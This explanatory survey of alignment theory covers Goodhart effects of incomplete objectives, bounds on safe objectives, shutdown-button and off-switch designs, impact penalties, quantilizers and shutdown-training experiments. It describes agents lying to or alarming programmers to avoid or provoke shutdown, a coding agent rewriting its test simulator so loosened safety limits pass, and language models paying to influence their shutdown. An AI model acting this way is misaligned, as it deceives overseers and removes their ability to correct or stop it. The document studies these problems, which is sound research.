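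## Theorems on objectives that leave something out

The power-seeking theorems mostly concern agents whose goals nobody knows. Other theorems concern how much people lose when an agent pursues an objective they wrote down incompletely.

Suppose people care about two things, a and b, which share 80 units of resources, so a + b = 80. Welfare is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either one adds less than the last. At the start, a is 16 and b is 64, so welfare is 4 + 8 = 12. The designers can measure only a, so they build an agent that maximizes a by moving resources out of b.

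| a (the agent's score) | b | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 12.00 |
| 40 | 40 | 12.65 |
| 64 | 16 | 12.00 |
| 80 | 0 | 8.94 |

The agent helps at first, because people had too little of a. Welfare peaks when the two are equal, returns to its starting level at 64 and 16, and ends about a quarter below that level. The agent's score rises throughout, so anyone watching only the score would see steady progress. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

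### What happens to the omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, proves a general version of this result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the agent's score depends on only some of them. Every attribute uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible value. The agent raises its score step by step until it gets as close to the maximum as it can.

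If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

This outcome isn't always bad for people, so a second theorem gives a condition for harm. The condition, called compactness, roughly means that changing the world's attributes far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds exactly when, for any level of utility, optimizing any incomplete score eventually pushes people down to that level or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns are sufficient for compactness if utility and cost are both sums over the attributes and the cost of increasing an attribute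 never approaches zero.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of these the designers include in the score.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem depends too heavily on how low the omitted attributes can go. In one of his examples, utility is happiness plus beauty, and resources limit the two so that 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. An agent that maximizes happiness drives beauty to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, utility ends at about 4.25, which is a loss for people who started with 3 of each but a gain for people who started with 2. If beauty could fall to −100, utility would end at about −96. The theorem shows that optimization would be disastrous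 if the omitted attributes could get bad enough, but it doesn't show that they can get that bad.

Neth also points out that compactness excludes every utility function with a floor. Welfare in the square-root example cannot fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't cover that example, even though the agent does harm in it. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When this condition holds, the agent leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

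The square-root example meets this condition, because b starts at 64 and welfare without any b is at most 8.94. If people had instead started with 9 units of a and 16 of b, and left the other 55 unused, welfare would have been 7, and the same agent would have raised it to 8.94. Whether a narrow objective does net harm therefore depends partly on how high welfare was before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested two remedies. One is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes as they are. In the square-root example, this prevents the harm but also any gain, since all the resources are in use. The other is to keep updating the score so that it measures whichever attribute currently adds the most welfare for the resources it uses. At the start, another unit of a adds about 0.12 to welfare and another unit of b adds about 0.06, so the designers should score a. At 40 units of each, another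 unit of either adds the same welfare, so the designers should stop. Updating the score works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and lets them change its objective.

Neth thinks the updating remedy requires too much information, because designers would have to measure every attribute and its effect on welfare. They use incomplete scores because they can't do that. He prefers the cruder rule of switching the agent off when things seem to be getting worse overall. This rule requires less information, but it still depends on the agent allowing people to switch it off.

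### How much designers would have to specify

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised the concern that the paper's results might not apply to real systems. One obvious reply to the results is that designers could write a better objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a safe objective would need to contain.

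In the model, every outcome has a true reward, which represents what people want, and a proxy reward. The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works. After learning this, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The policy's value is its expected true reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare this value with two reference points. The first, the contemporary value, is the best average value a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or what people want. For their coding agent at an electricity company, this is roughly the value of the grid as its staff run it now. An agent that acts at random stays close to this value, because large-scale damage takes competence. Random edits to the grid's software would be unlikely to produce a change that anyone accepted.

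The primordial value is the value people can expect when a highly capable agent understands the environment but maximizes a reward unrelated to their preferences. Neither agent has information about what people want, but this one can bring about whatever outcome its reward favors. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero, because the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people. They define a catastrophe as a value below some threshold between the two reference points.

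Most outages on the grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. To reduce outages, the coding agent loosens the limits, then rewrites the simulator that tests its code so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid either trick once they knew about it, but they would need an objective that also rules out the tricks they haven't thought of.

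The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

Here T is the threshold for catastrophe, and q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The part in square brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

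A simplified case explains why the bound includes 1/p. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which, so to be sure of a safe result, they need a proxy that ranks a safe outcome first in every group. Picking a safe outcome takes about 10 bits per group, because 2^10 is about 1,000, so a million groups take about 10 million bits.

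Ten million bits is a little over a megabyte, which is easy to supply. The argument that safe objectives are impractical depends on much larger numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent, including all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designers might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses. The terabyte figure may be far too high, because the bound depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome. This can be far less than a full record if many records differ only in ways nobody cares about.

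The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. A second theorem allows for clusters of outcomes with the same value. The bound stays just as high if the outcomes in each cluster are either all attainable or all out of reach, which Marklund and colleagues consider a natural assumption when the environment is predictable. But if one cluster contained every outcome in which the grid runs much as it does today, a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to the part in square brackets. The amount of information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how people's values generalize, which Marklund and colleagues mostly leave to future work.

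### Why a weaker agent can do better

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that values proxy reward but is penalized for moving away from uninformed behavior. A parameter, λ, controls how much weight the agent gives the reward. When λ is close to zero, the agent achieves about the contemporary value. When λ is very large, it behaves almost like a full maximizer, which leads to catastrophe if the proxy contains too little information.

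The theorem is that, however few bits the designers can supply, some proxy and some λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies turn out to be better than others. The square-root example is similar. An agent that can move only 24 units from b produces the highest possible welfare. One that can move 48 leaves welfare where it started, and one that can move all 64 makes people worse off.

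Developers already limit optimization in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to an earlier version of itself during reinforcement learning or by stopping training early. But the theorem shows only that a good setting exists. To find it, designers would have to notice when welfare stops rising, and their score doesn't measure welfare. Limiting the agent also reduces how much good it can do.

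### Fixed objectives, outcomes and full optimization

The information bound applies only if designers fix the objective in advance. In the simplified case, if they could wait until the agent had learned which group of outcomes was attainable, they would need about 10 bits rather than 10 million. Marklund and colleagues accept that continually updating the objective would make the designers' task easier, since the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and people could react to what it did. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the theorem describes how people will use advanced AI. However, an agent that maximizes its current objective may have reason to resist the updates, as Bostrom argued.

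The objective in the model also depends only on outcomes. Designers can instead judge an agent's actions, for example by training it to imitate people. An imitator has no incentive to search for strategies that people would never use, but it also won't find a cure for cancer if people don't know how to. Marklund and colleagues expect the main benefits of superintelligence to come from objectives based on outcomes. Developers will therefore have strong reasons to use such objectives even if imitation is safer.

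The remaining assumption is that the agent fully optimizes its objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no trained model does this. A network of limited size can't represent every possible solution, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and the training process stops before finding the best settings. Marklund and colleagues also note that developers often freeze a model's parameters before deployment, and that a frozen model isn't explicitly optimizing an objective based on outcomes. They leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

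Maier and colleagues do not find imperfect training reassuring, because the objective already differs from what people want, and imperfect training makes the model's behavior differ from the objective as well. They draw on earlier mathematical work on when such differences become harmful. Suppose 10,000 candidate models each get a score equal to their true quality plus an error. Quality ranges from 0 to 10, and nearly all the errors are below 1, but ten of the models have an error of 100. Those ten will have the highest scores, whatever their quality. Selecting the top scorers works when extreme values of quality are more common than extreme errors, and fails in the opposite case. It can do harm if the largest errors tend to occur in low-quality models.

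Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because an objective leaves so much unconstrained. They also argue that nobody can know in advance which case applies. This uncertainty supports their call for a precautionary limit on optimization, but makes it hard to say that the harmful case is likely.

### Passing a test and failing afterwards

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, from July 2026, examines how strict a test would have to be to catch a bad objective before designers deploy an agent. In one example, an agent controls two switches on a railroad. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, which makes them crash. The agent agrees with people about the first three options but gives the crash a value of 1. It therefore passes a test that requires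 agreement on 75 percent of the options, and then crashes the trains because it values that option most.

Twenty switches would have about a million possible settings, and the agent could agree with people about all but one. If people rate no state as perfect, only a test that requires complete agreement excludes every catastrophic agent. A looser test is enough if people rate many states as perfect, because a catastrophic agent would have to misjudge all of those too. With 50 perfect states out of 100, it would have to disagree with people about at least 51 states.

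The paper also considers worlds whose states vary continuously, such as the positions of atoms in a box. For any test that allows even a tiny rate of disagreement, some value function passes it and still leads to the worst possible state under enough optimization. The proof takes people's real values and adds a very narrow spike at the state people like least. A test that samples states will almost always miss the spike, but an agent that searches for the highest value will eventually find it.

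This is a good reason not to treat a high average test score as proof of safety. According to the paper, though, its spike isn't a natural thing for an agent to value, and the proof shows only that such value functions exist.

Another theorem in the paper covers agents that care about everything people care about but make the wrong tradeoffs. Suppose the agent in the square-root example maximizes 2a + b. It values b, but it moves everything into a, because each unit is worth twice as much there. Welfare again ends at 8.94. If the agent maximizes 2√a + √b instead, it stops at a = 64 and b = 16, and welfare is back at 12. Both objectives weight a twice as heavily as b, but only the second includes diminishing returns.

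An agent that values every attribute will at least not waste resources. It ends up in a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. In the example, the worst such state has a welfare of 8.94, but in other environments it could be far worse.

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so pursuing the goal averages about 1 per step. If the designers mistakenly add a reward of 50 for each step spent in the intermediate state, the agent does best by staying there and never reaching the goal, because it can collect the smaller reward continuously.

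### How much loss counts as a catastrophe

The agent in the square-root example costs people about a quarter of their welfare, which is a loss but not obviously a catastrophe. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues give a formula for the degree of catastrophe. It uses the baseline value, B, which people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the orthogonal value, O, which comes from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. A value V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if:

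V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B

In the paper's grid example, people gradually move the state of a small world toward a location they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that reduces the value to 3.9 has caused half of the loss between them. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the starting state, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements that people would have made without the agent, so a catastrophe can consist partly of losing that progress.

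The paper explains the orthogonal value with *Minecraft*, a video game about building with blocks. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or empty air, but it can't describe a city that someone spent years building, so the city would be gone. It also can't describe a city designed to horrify its builder, so the orthogonal value is well above the worst possible one. This fits the classic problem, in which the agent is indifferent to people rather than malicious.

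Marklund and colleagues used a different reference point in an early version of their March paper, which was what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They later considered this problematic because it depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. A definition of catastrophe shouldn't assume that such an agent would cause one.

The definition applies to any agent, but the theorems about harm assume one that is already capable enough to push its objective to an extreme. They don't model how it gets that capability or competition from other agents. Except for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version with regular updates, they also don't model people noticing the damage and intervening. Neth points out that the results on omitted attributes describe only the long run, not how quickly the harm occurs. In the square-root example, people are worse off than at the start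 once the agent has moved more than 48 units, which takes 48 days at one unit a day or 48 seconds at one unit a second.

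## Agent designs the problem inspired

Neth's rule of switching off a harmful agent fails if the agent resists, and an agent that maximizes a fixed utility function usually has a reason to resist. Since about 2014, researchers have tried to design agents that don't have this reason, or that do less damage when their goals are wrong.

Much of the early work came from MIRI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described the challenges of building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying good goals, and getting the agent to help its programmers fix their mistakes. They wanted to develop the theory before the machines were built, and compared their task to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon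 described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do this, but the idea helps explain why practical chess programs work.

MIRI hoped to find similar foundations for general intelligence. One of its topics was decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. Another was logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it hasn't had time to work out, such as a distant digit of pi. Progress on these topics might make an agent more reliable at pursuing a goal, but wouldn't make the goal a good one. The work on programmers' mistakes bears more directly on the classic problem.

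### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair or report broken safety measures. If it builds new systems or rewrites itself, the programmers must still be able to correct the result.

The paper studies a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should not try to prevent or cause the press. Any machine it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

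One simple design gives the agent its normal utility function until someone presses the button, and a reward for shutting down after that. The difficulty is choosing the size of the reward. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can lie to them, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Either takes some effort and reduces the value of its normal work to 9. Its expected utilities are:

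| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Lie to them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent lies if the reward for shutdown is 4 and alarms the programmers if it is 20. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with too large a reward might do harm on purpose to get people to press the shutdown button. A reward of 10 works only while the agent's normal work is also worth 10. If luck raises the value of that work to 15, the agent again has a reason to avoid shutdown.

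Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps the two sides balanced. For each action the agent might take, it adds a correction to the shutdown utility:

correction = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses)

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't accept any loss in its normal goal to change the probability of a press.

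They also found two serious failures. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take a little extra time. Skipping this step lowers the agent's expected shutdown utility, but the correction makes up the loss, so the agent won't spend even a moment on it.

The other failure arises because the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then an unpressed button always means heads, so the agent expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news,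 so that people would press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about consequences might solve the coin problem, but that the machinery problem would be harder. They also rejected the obvious fix, penalizing manipulation, because the agent would still have an incentive to influence its programmers and would search for ways the penalty didn't cover. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a construction project, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

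Some learning algorithms already have a limited form of indifference. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an agent trained with Q-learning, a common method, behaves as if it will always act optimally in the future, so it effectively ignores the possibility that people will change its software. Such an agent doesn't learn to resist interruption, but it also has no reason to protect people's ability to interrupt it.

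*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would press its own shutdown button and harm nobody, which would also warn its developers that it had dangerous abilities. Soares and colleagues' objection that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down still applies, though the paper argues that this problem is not so serious. The argument is most convincing when the agent can easily reach the button, because it would then gain nothing by threatening people.

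### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) leaves the off switch out of the robot's utility function. The robot tries to maximize what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is. It can take an action immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

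Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human errs 20 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2. Waiting is the best choice in both cases because the human's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good. If a random event such as lightning switched the robot off instead, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

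The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Act immediately | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to one who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

With these payoffs, the robot stops deferring to the fallible human once its confidence passes about 89 percent. Once it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, the robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

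A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot can also be wrongly confident, and designers can't solve this by making it extremely unsure. A robot that knows too little about what people want can't choose useful actions to propose, and in the paper's simulations extra uncertainty did more harm when more actions were available. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision whether to switch it off. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

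*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make a robot ignore an order to shut down. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a human and a robot share a payoff but only the human knows what determines it. In Carey's example, the robot has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error, which can make a loss of 50 for the human look like a gain of 54. In the 5 percent of cases where the error and the harmful situation coincide, the robot ignores the order because no order could change its decision. The average loss from this is 2.5, while the human can never gain more than 2, so the human would be better off without the robot.

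Hard-coding the robot to obey the order solves this version of the problem, but fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the situation where the order works. This is a serious weakness, because people need an off switch most when the rest of the design has gone wrong. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with an agent whose task is to maximize people's inner satisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and run tests to find out, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

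A correct design can also bypass the switch if the agent knows things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

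| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often. If the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision, but communicating everything may be impossible when a superintelligence knows far more than a person can absorb.

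### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to leave the rest of the world alone, even if nobody has listed what is in it:

score = task reward − λ × impact

Here λ sets how much the agent cares about its impact. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure of impact called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the agent's current situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing:

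impact = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

R measures how easily the agent can reach state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paperclip example, poisoning the river makes every state with a clean river unreachable. If those are half of all states, the impact is 0.5, and any λ above 2 makes the penalty outweigh the one extra paperclip. The designers don't have to mention the river, but the agent's model of the world has to distinguish a clean river from a poisoned one.

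Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. Their measure uses a set of other goals, which designers can choose at random, and asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue them:

impact = average over the other goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Q is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i after each choice. This measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. Disabling an off switch would help the agent with most goals, so it counts as a large impact. A measure that counted only losses would give the agent no reason to leave the switch alone.

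Researchers tested both measures in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. An ordinary agent took that path, but agents with either penalty took a longer one that left the box movable. In another grid, an agent with attainable utility preservation did not disable its off switch, even though it could have earned more reward by doing so.

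The agent's behavior depends on the baseline used to measure change. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna's grids, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent takes the sushi off the belt because the meal would be a change. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another grid, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both mistakes, but the comparison must cover enough of the future to include delayed harm.

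These penalties are hard to scale up. No one can average over every state of the real world, so designers would need a simplified description of it, which could leave out the same things the original objective did. They would also have to choose λ without knowing how much harm is possible. If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

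The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 while at MIRI, limits optimization directly. The designers start with a distribution of plans they trust, such as the plans careful employees would come up with. The agent ranks these by its utility function, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random.

The agent keeps a fraction q of the distribution, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm can therefore rise to at most 1/q times its usual level, whatever the utility function leaves out. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would destroy a city, and a faulty utility function ranks it first. An employee would choose it 0.01 percent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent would choose it 1 percent of the time, and a maximizer would always choose it.

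That may still be far too often. After 100 such decisions, the agent has a 63 percent chance of having picked the disastrous plan at least once. The guarantee also weakens if the agent chooses each step of a plan separately. With q = 10 percent and ten steps, a particular sequence of steps could become up to 10 billion times as likely, so the agent should choose among whole plans. Like an imitator, the agent also can't choose a plan that the people it draws on would never think of.

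*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends designs like this because its theorems show that a disastrous goal can pass a very strict test. A quantilizer is safer than a maximizer in that case, but how safe it is depends on how rare disastrous plans are in the distribution people trust.

### Agents that don't care when they shut down

Elliott Thornley returned to the shutdown button with a theorem published in 2024, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. The assumptions include that the agent has transitive preferences, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering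 itself.

Thorstad objects to the last of these assumptions. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cared about people's wishes would distinguish between obeying a request to shut down and defying one. It would also take the request as evidence that carrying on might be dangerous. Like his bank example, this objection is a good reason not to apply the theorem to every trained system, but it doesn't help with the classic agent, whose goal gives people's wishes no weight.

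The theorem still allows an agent that has no preference between the two outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to be like this. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers a good report on Tuesday to a bad one on Tuesday, and a good report on Friday to a bad one on Friday. But it has no preference between shutting down on Tuesday and on Friday, even if Friday's report would be better. This lack of preference is like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences ignores the probabilities of different shutdown times, so it won't give anything up to change them.

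Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Each agent faces the same situation many times, and the more often it has chosen a shutdown time, the less reward it gets for choosing that time again. It gets the most reward by varying the shutdown time at random and doing the task as well as possible before each shutdown.

The method worked well in gridworlds where agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. On new grids, agents trained with the method, using two standard algorithms, collected about 74 percent of the value available in the time they had chosen. Agents trained with an ordinary reward collected 67 and 64 percent, and always chose the same run length on any given grid.

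The team then trained four language models on written choices about when to shut down, and tested them on a kind of question left out of the training. In one example, a model has to summarize a legal case. It has a 65 percent chance of shutting down early and scoring 3, and a 35 percent chance of shutting down late and scoring 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent, but this lowers the two scores to 1 and 7. The script raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a maximizer writes it. An agent with the intended preferences doesn't, because the script makes its work worse whether it shuts down early or late.

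The researchers found that the order of the options had distorted some of their earlier results, and reran the tests with the order randomized. The October 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives the share of answers in which each model paid to influence its shutdown:

| Model | Ordinary training | Thornley's method | Ordinary training, small gain | Thornley's method, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
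| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

In the last two columns, influencing shutdown raises the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The method consistently changed the models' choices, and results on control questions suggest that it didn't just make them more random. But on the main test, every model still gave something up to influence its shutdown in at least about two-thirds of its answers, so the method is far from a dependable safeguard. The models were also only answering questions about shutdown, not acting to avoid it.

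Thorstad thinks such agents could be much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps or, by pressing a button, any number of coins in five. An agent with Thornley's preferences still picks the two-step option half the time, however many coins it gives up. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. Thornley argues that the loss matters less in practice, where shutdown is uncertain and an agent can do good work for as long as it runs.

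If making these preferences reliable is as hard as giving an agent good goals, they would be a poor backup. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the rule is simple and trainers can see when an agent shuts down. The researchers plan to test this by comparing how well different rules carry over to new situations.

### An AI that explains instead of acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a non-agentic system called "Scientist AI". Like Drexler's plan to divide AI work among many bounded services, it is meant to provide much of the benefit of advanced AI without an open-ended goal. One part generates theories that explain observed data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both parts give probabilities, so the system can report its uncertainty.

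A language model trained on human writing learns to produce what people would write, including their deceptions. The Scientist AI would instead treat a person's statement as an event to explain. Bengio and colleagues expect it to help human researchers and, later, help people build superintelligent systems more safely. It could also act as a guardrail for other developers' agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

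A guardrail's threshold would have to depend on how many actions the agent takes. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a one in 1,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions could cause up to ten such harms on average. An agent might also search for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, which is the Goodhart problem again.

Goals could also appear in the system without anyone intending them. To reduce this risk, Bengio and colleagues would keep the system's training objective independent of its effects on the real world, so that it can't improve its score by making its predictions come true. A user could still build an agent by connecting the system to a program that has a goal, as in Armstrong's oracle argument.

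### What reached training practice

Learning goals from people is the most developed of these designs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and developers usually turn those comparisons into a score and train the model to maximize it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* describes this as giving the model a partial encoding of human values. But unlike the robot in the off-switch game, a model trained this way isn't designed to stay unsure of its objective and defer to people for that reason. Garber and colleagues cite research showing that when people see only part of what a model did, this training can reward work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

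Developers also limit optimization in ways that resemble a quantilizer. They keep a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, and they sometimes generate several answers and use the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of n answers makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, which is the same kind of guarantee a quantilizer gives. How much safety this provides depends on how likely the model was to write a harmful answer in the first place.

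Companies also train language models to accept correction, but they do this by rewarding that behavior rather than by constructing a utility function that gives the model no reason to resist. So far, utility indifference and the side-effect penalties have mostly been studied in theory and gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies could add Thornley's method to their existing training environments by letting agents request more time or spend resources to keep running. They plan to test it on agents that use computers, websites and command lines, and so could take real steps to avoid shutdown.

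## How deep learning changed the assumptions

Utility indifference, side-effect penalties and quantilizers all start from a utility function that a programmer has written. Developers don't write one for a language model. They choose the training data and the scoring rules, and the model gets any goals it has from training. Theorists also used to picture a machine that took its orders literally and planned and acted entirely on its own. Language models usually understand what people mean, and the early ones hardly acted at all, so by 2023 much of the classic picture looked out of date. Part of it looks more relevant now that companies train models to work on their own for hours.

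### Where a trained model's goals come from

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next word in a huge collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word more probable. People with very different aims wrote that text, so the network learns to continue a lab report, a prayer or a ransom note. Drexler wrote in 2023 that a model at this stage can play many human characters but has only a weak tendency toward any one of them.

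Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on people's comparisons of its answers. A second network, the reward model, turns the comparisons into a score r for each answer:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

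In the simplest algorithm of this kind, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a reward R, and the algorithm moves the parameters:

change in parameters = step size × R × direction that makes this attempt more probable

During training, the reward determines how far the model's parameters move, but the model doesn't have to observe the reward or represent it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that people are therefore wrong to treat the reward function as the trained agent's utility function. Reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, which may not have been about reward.

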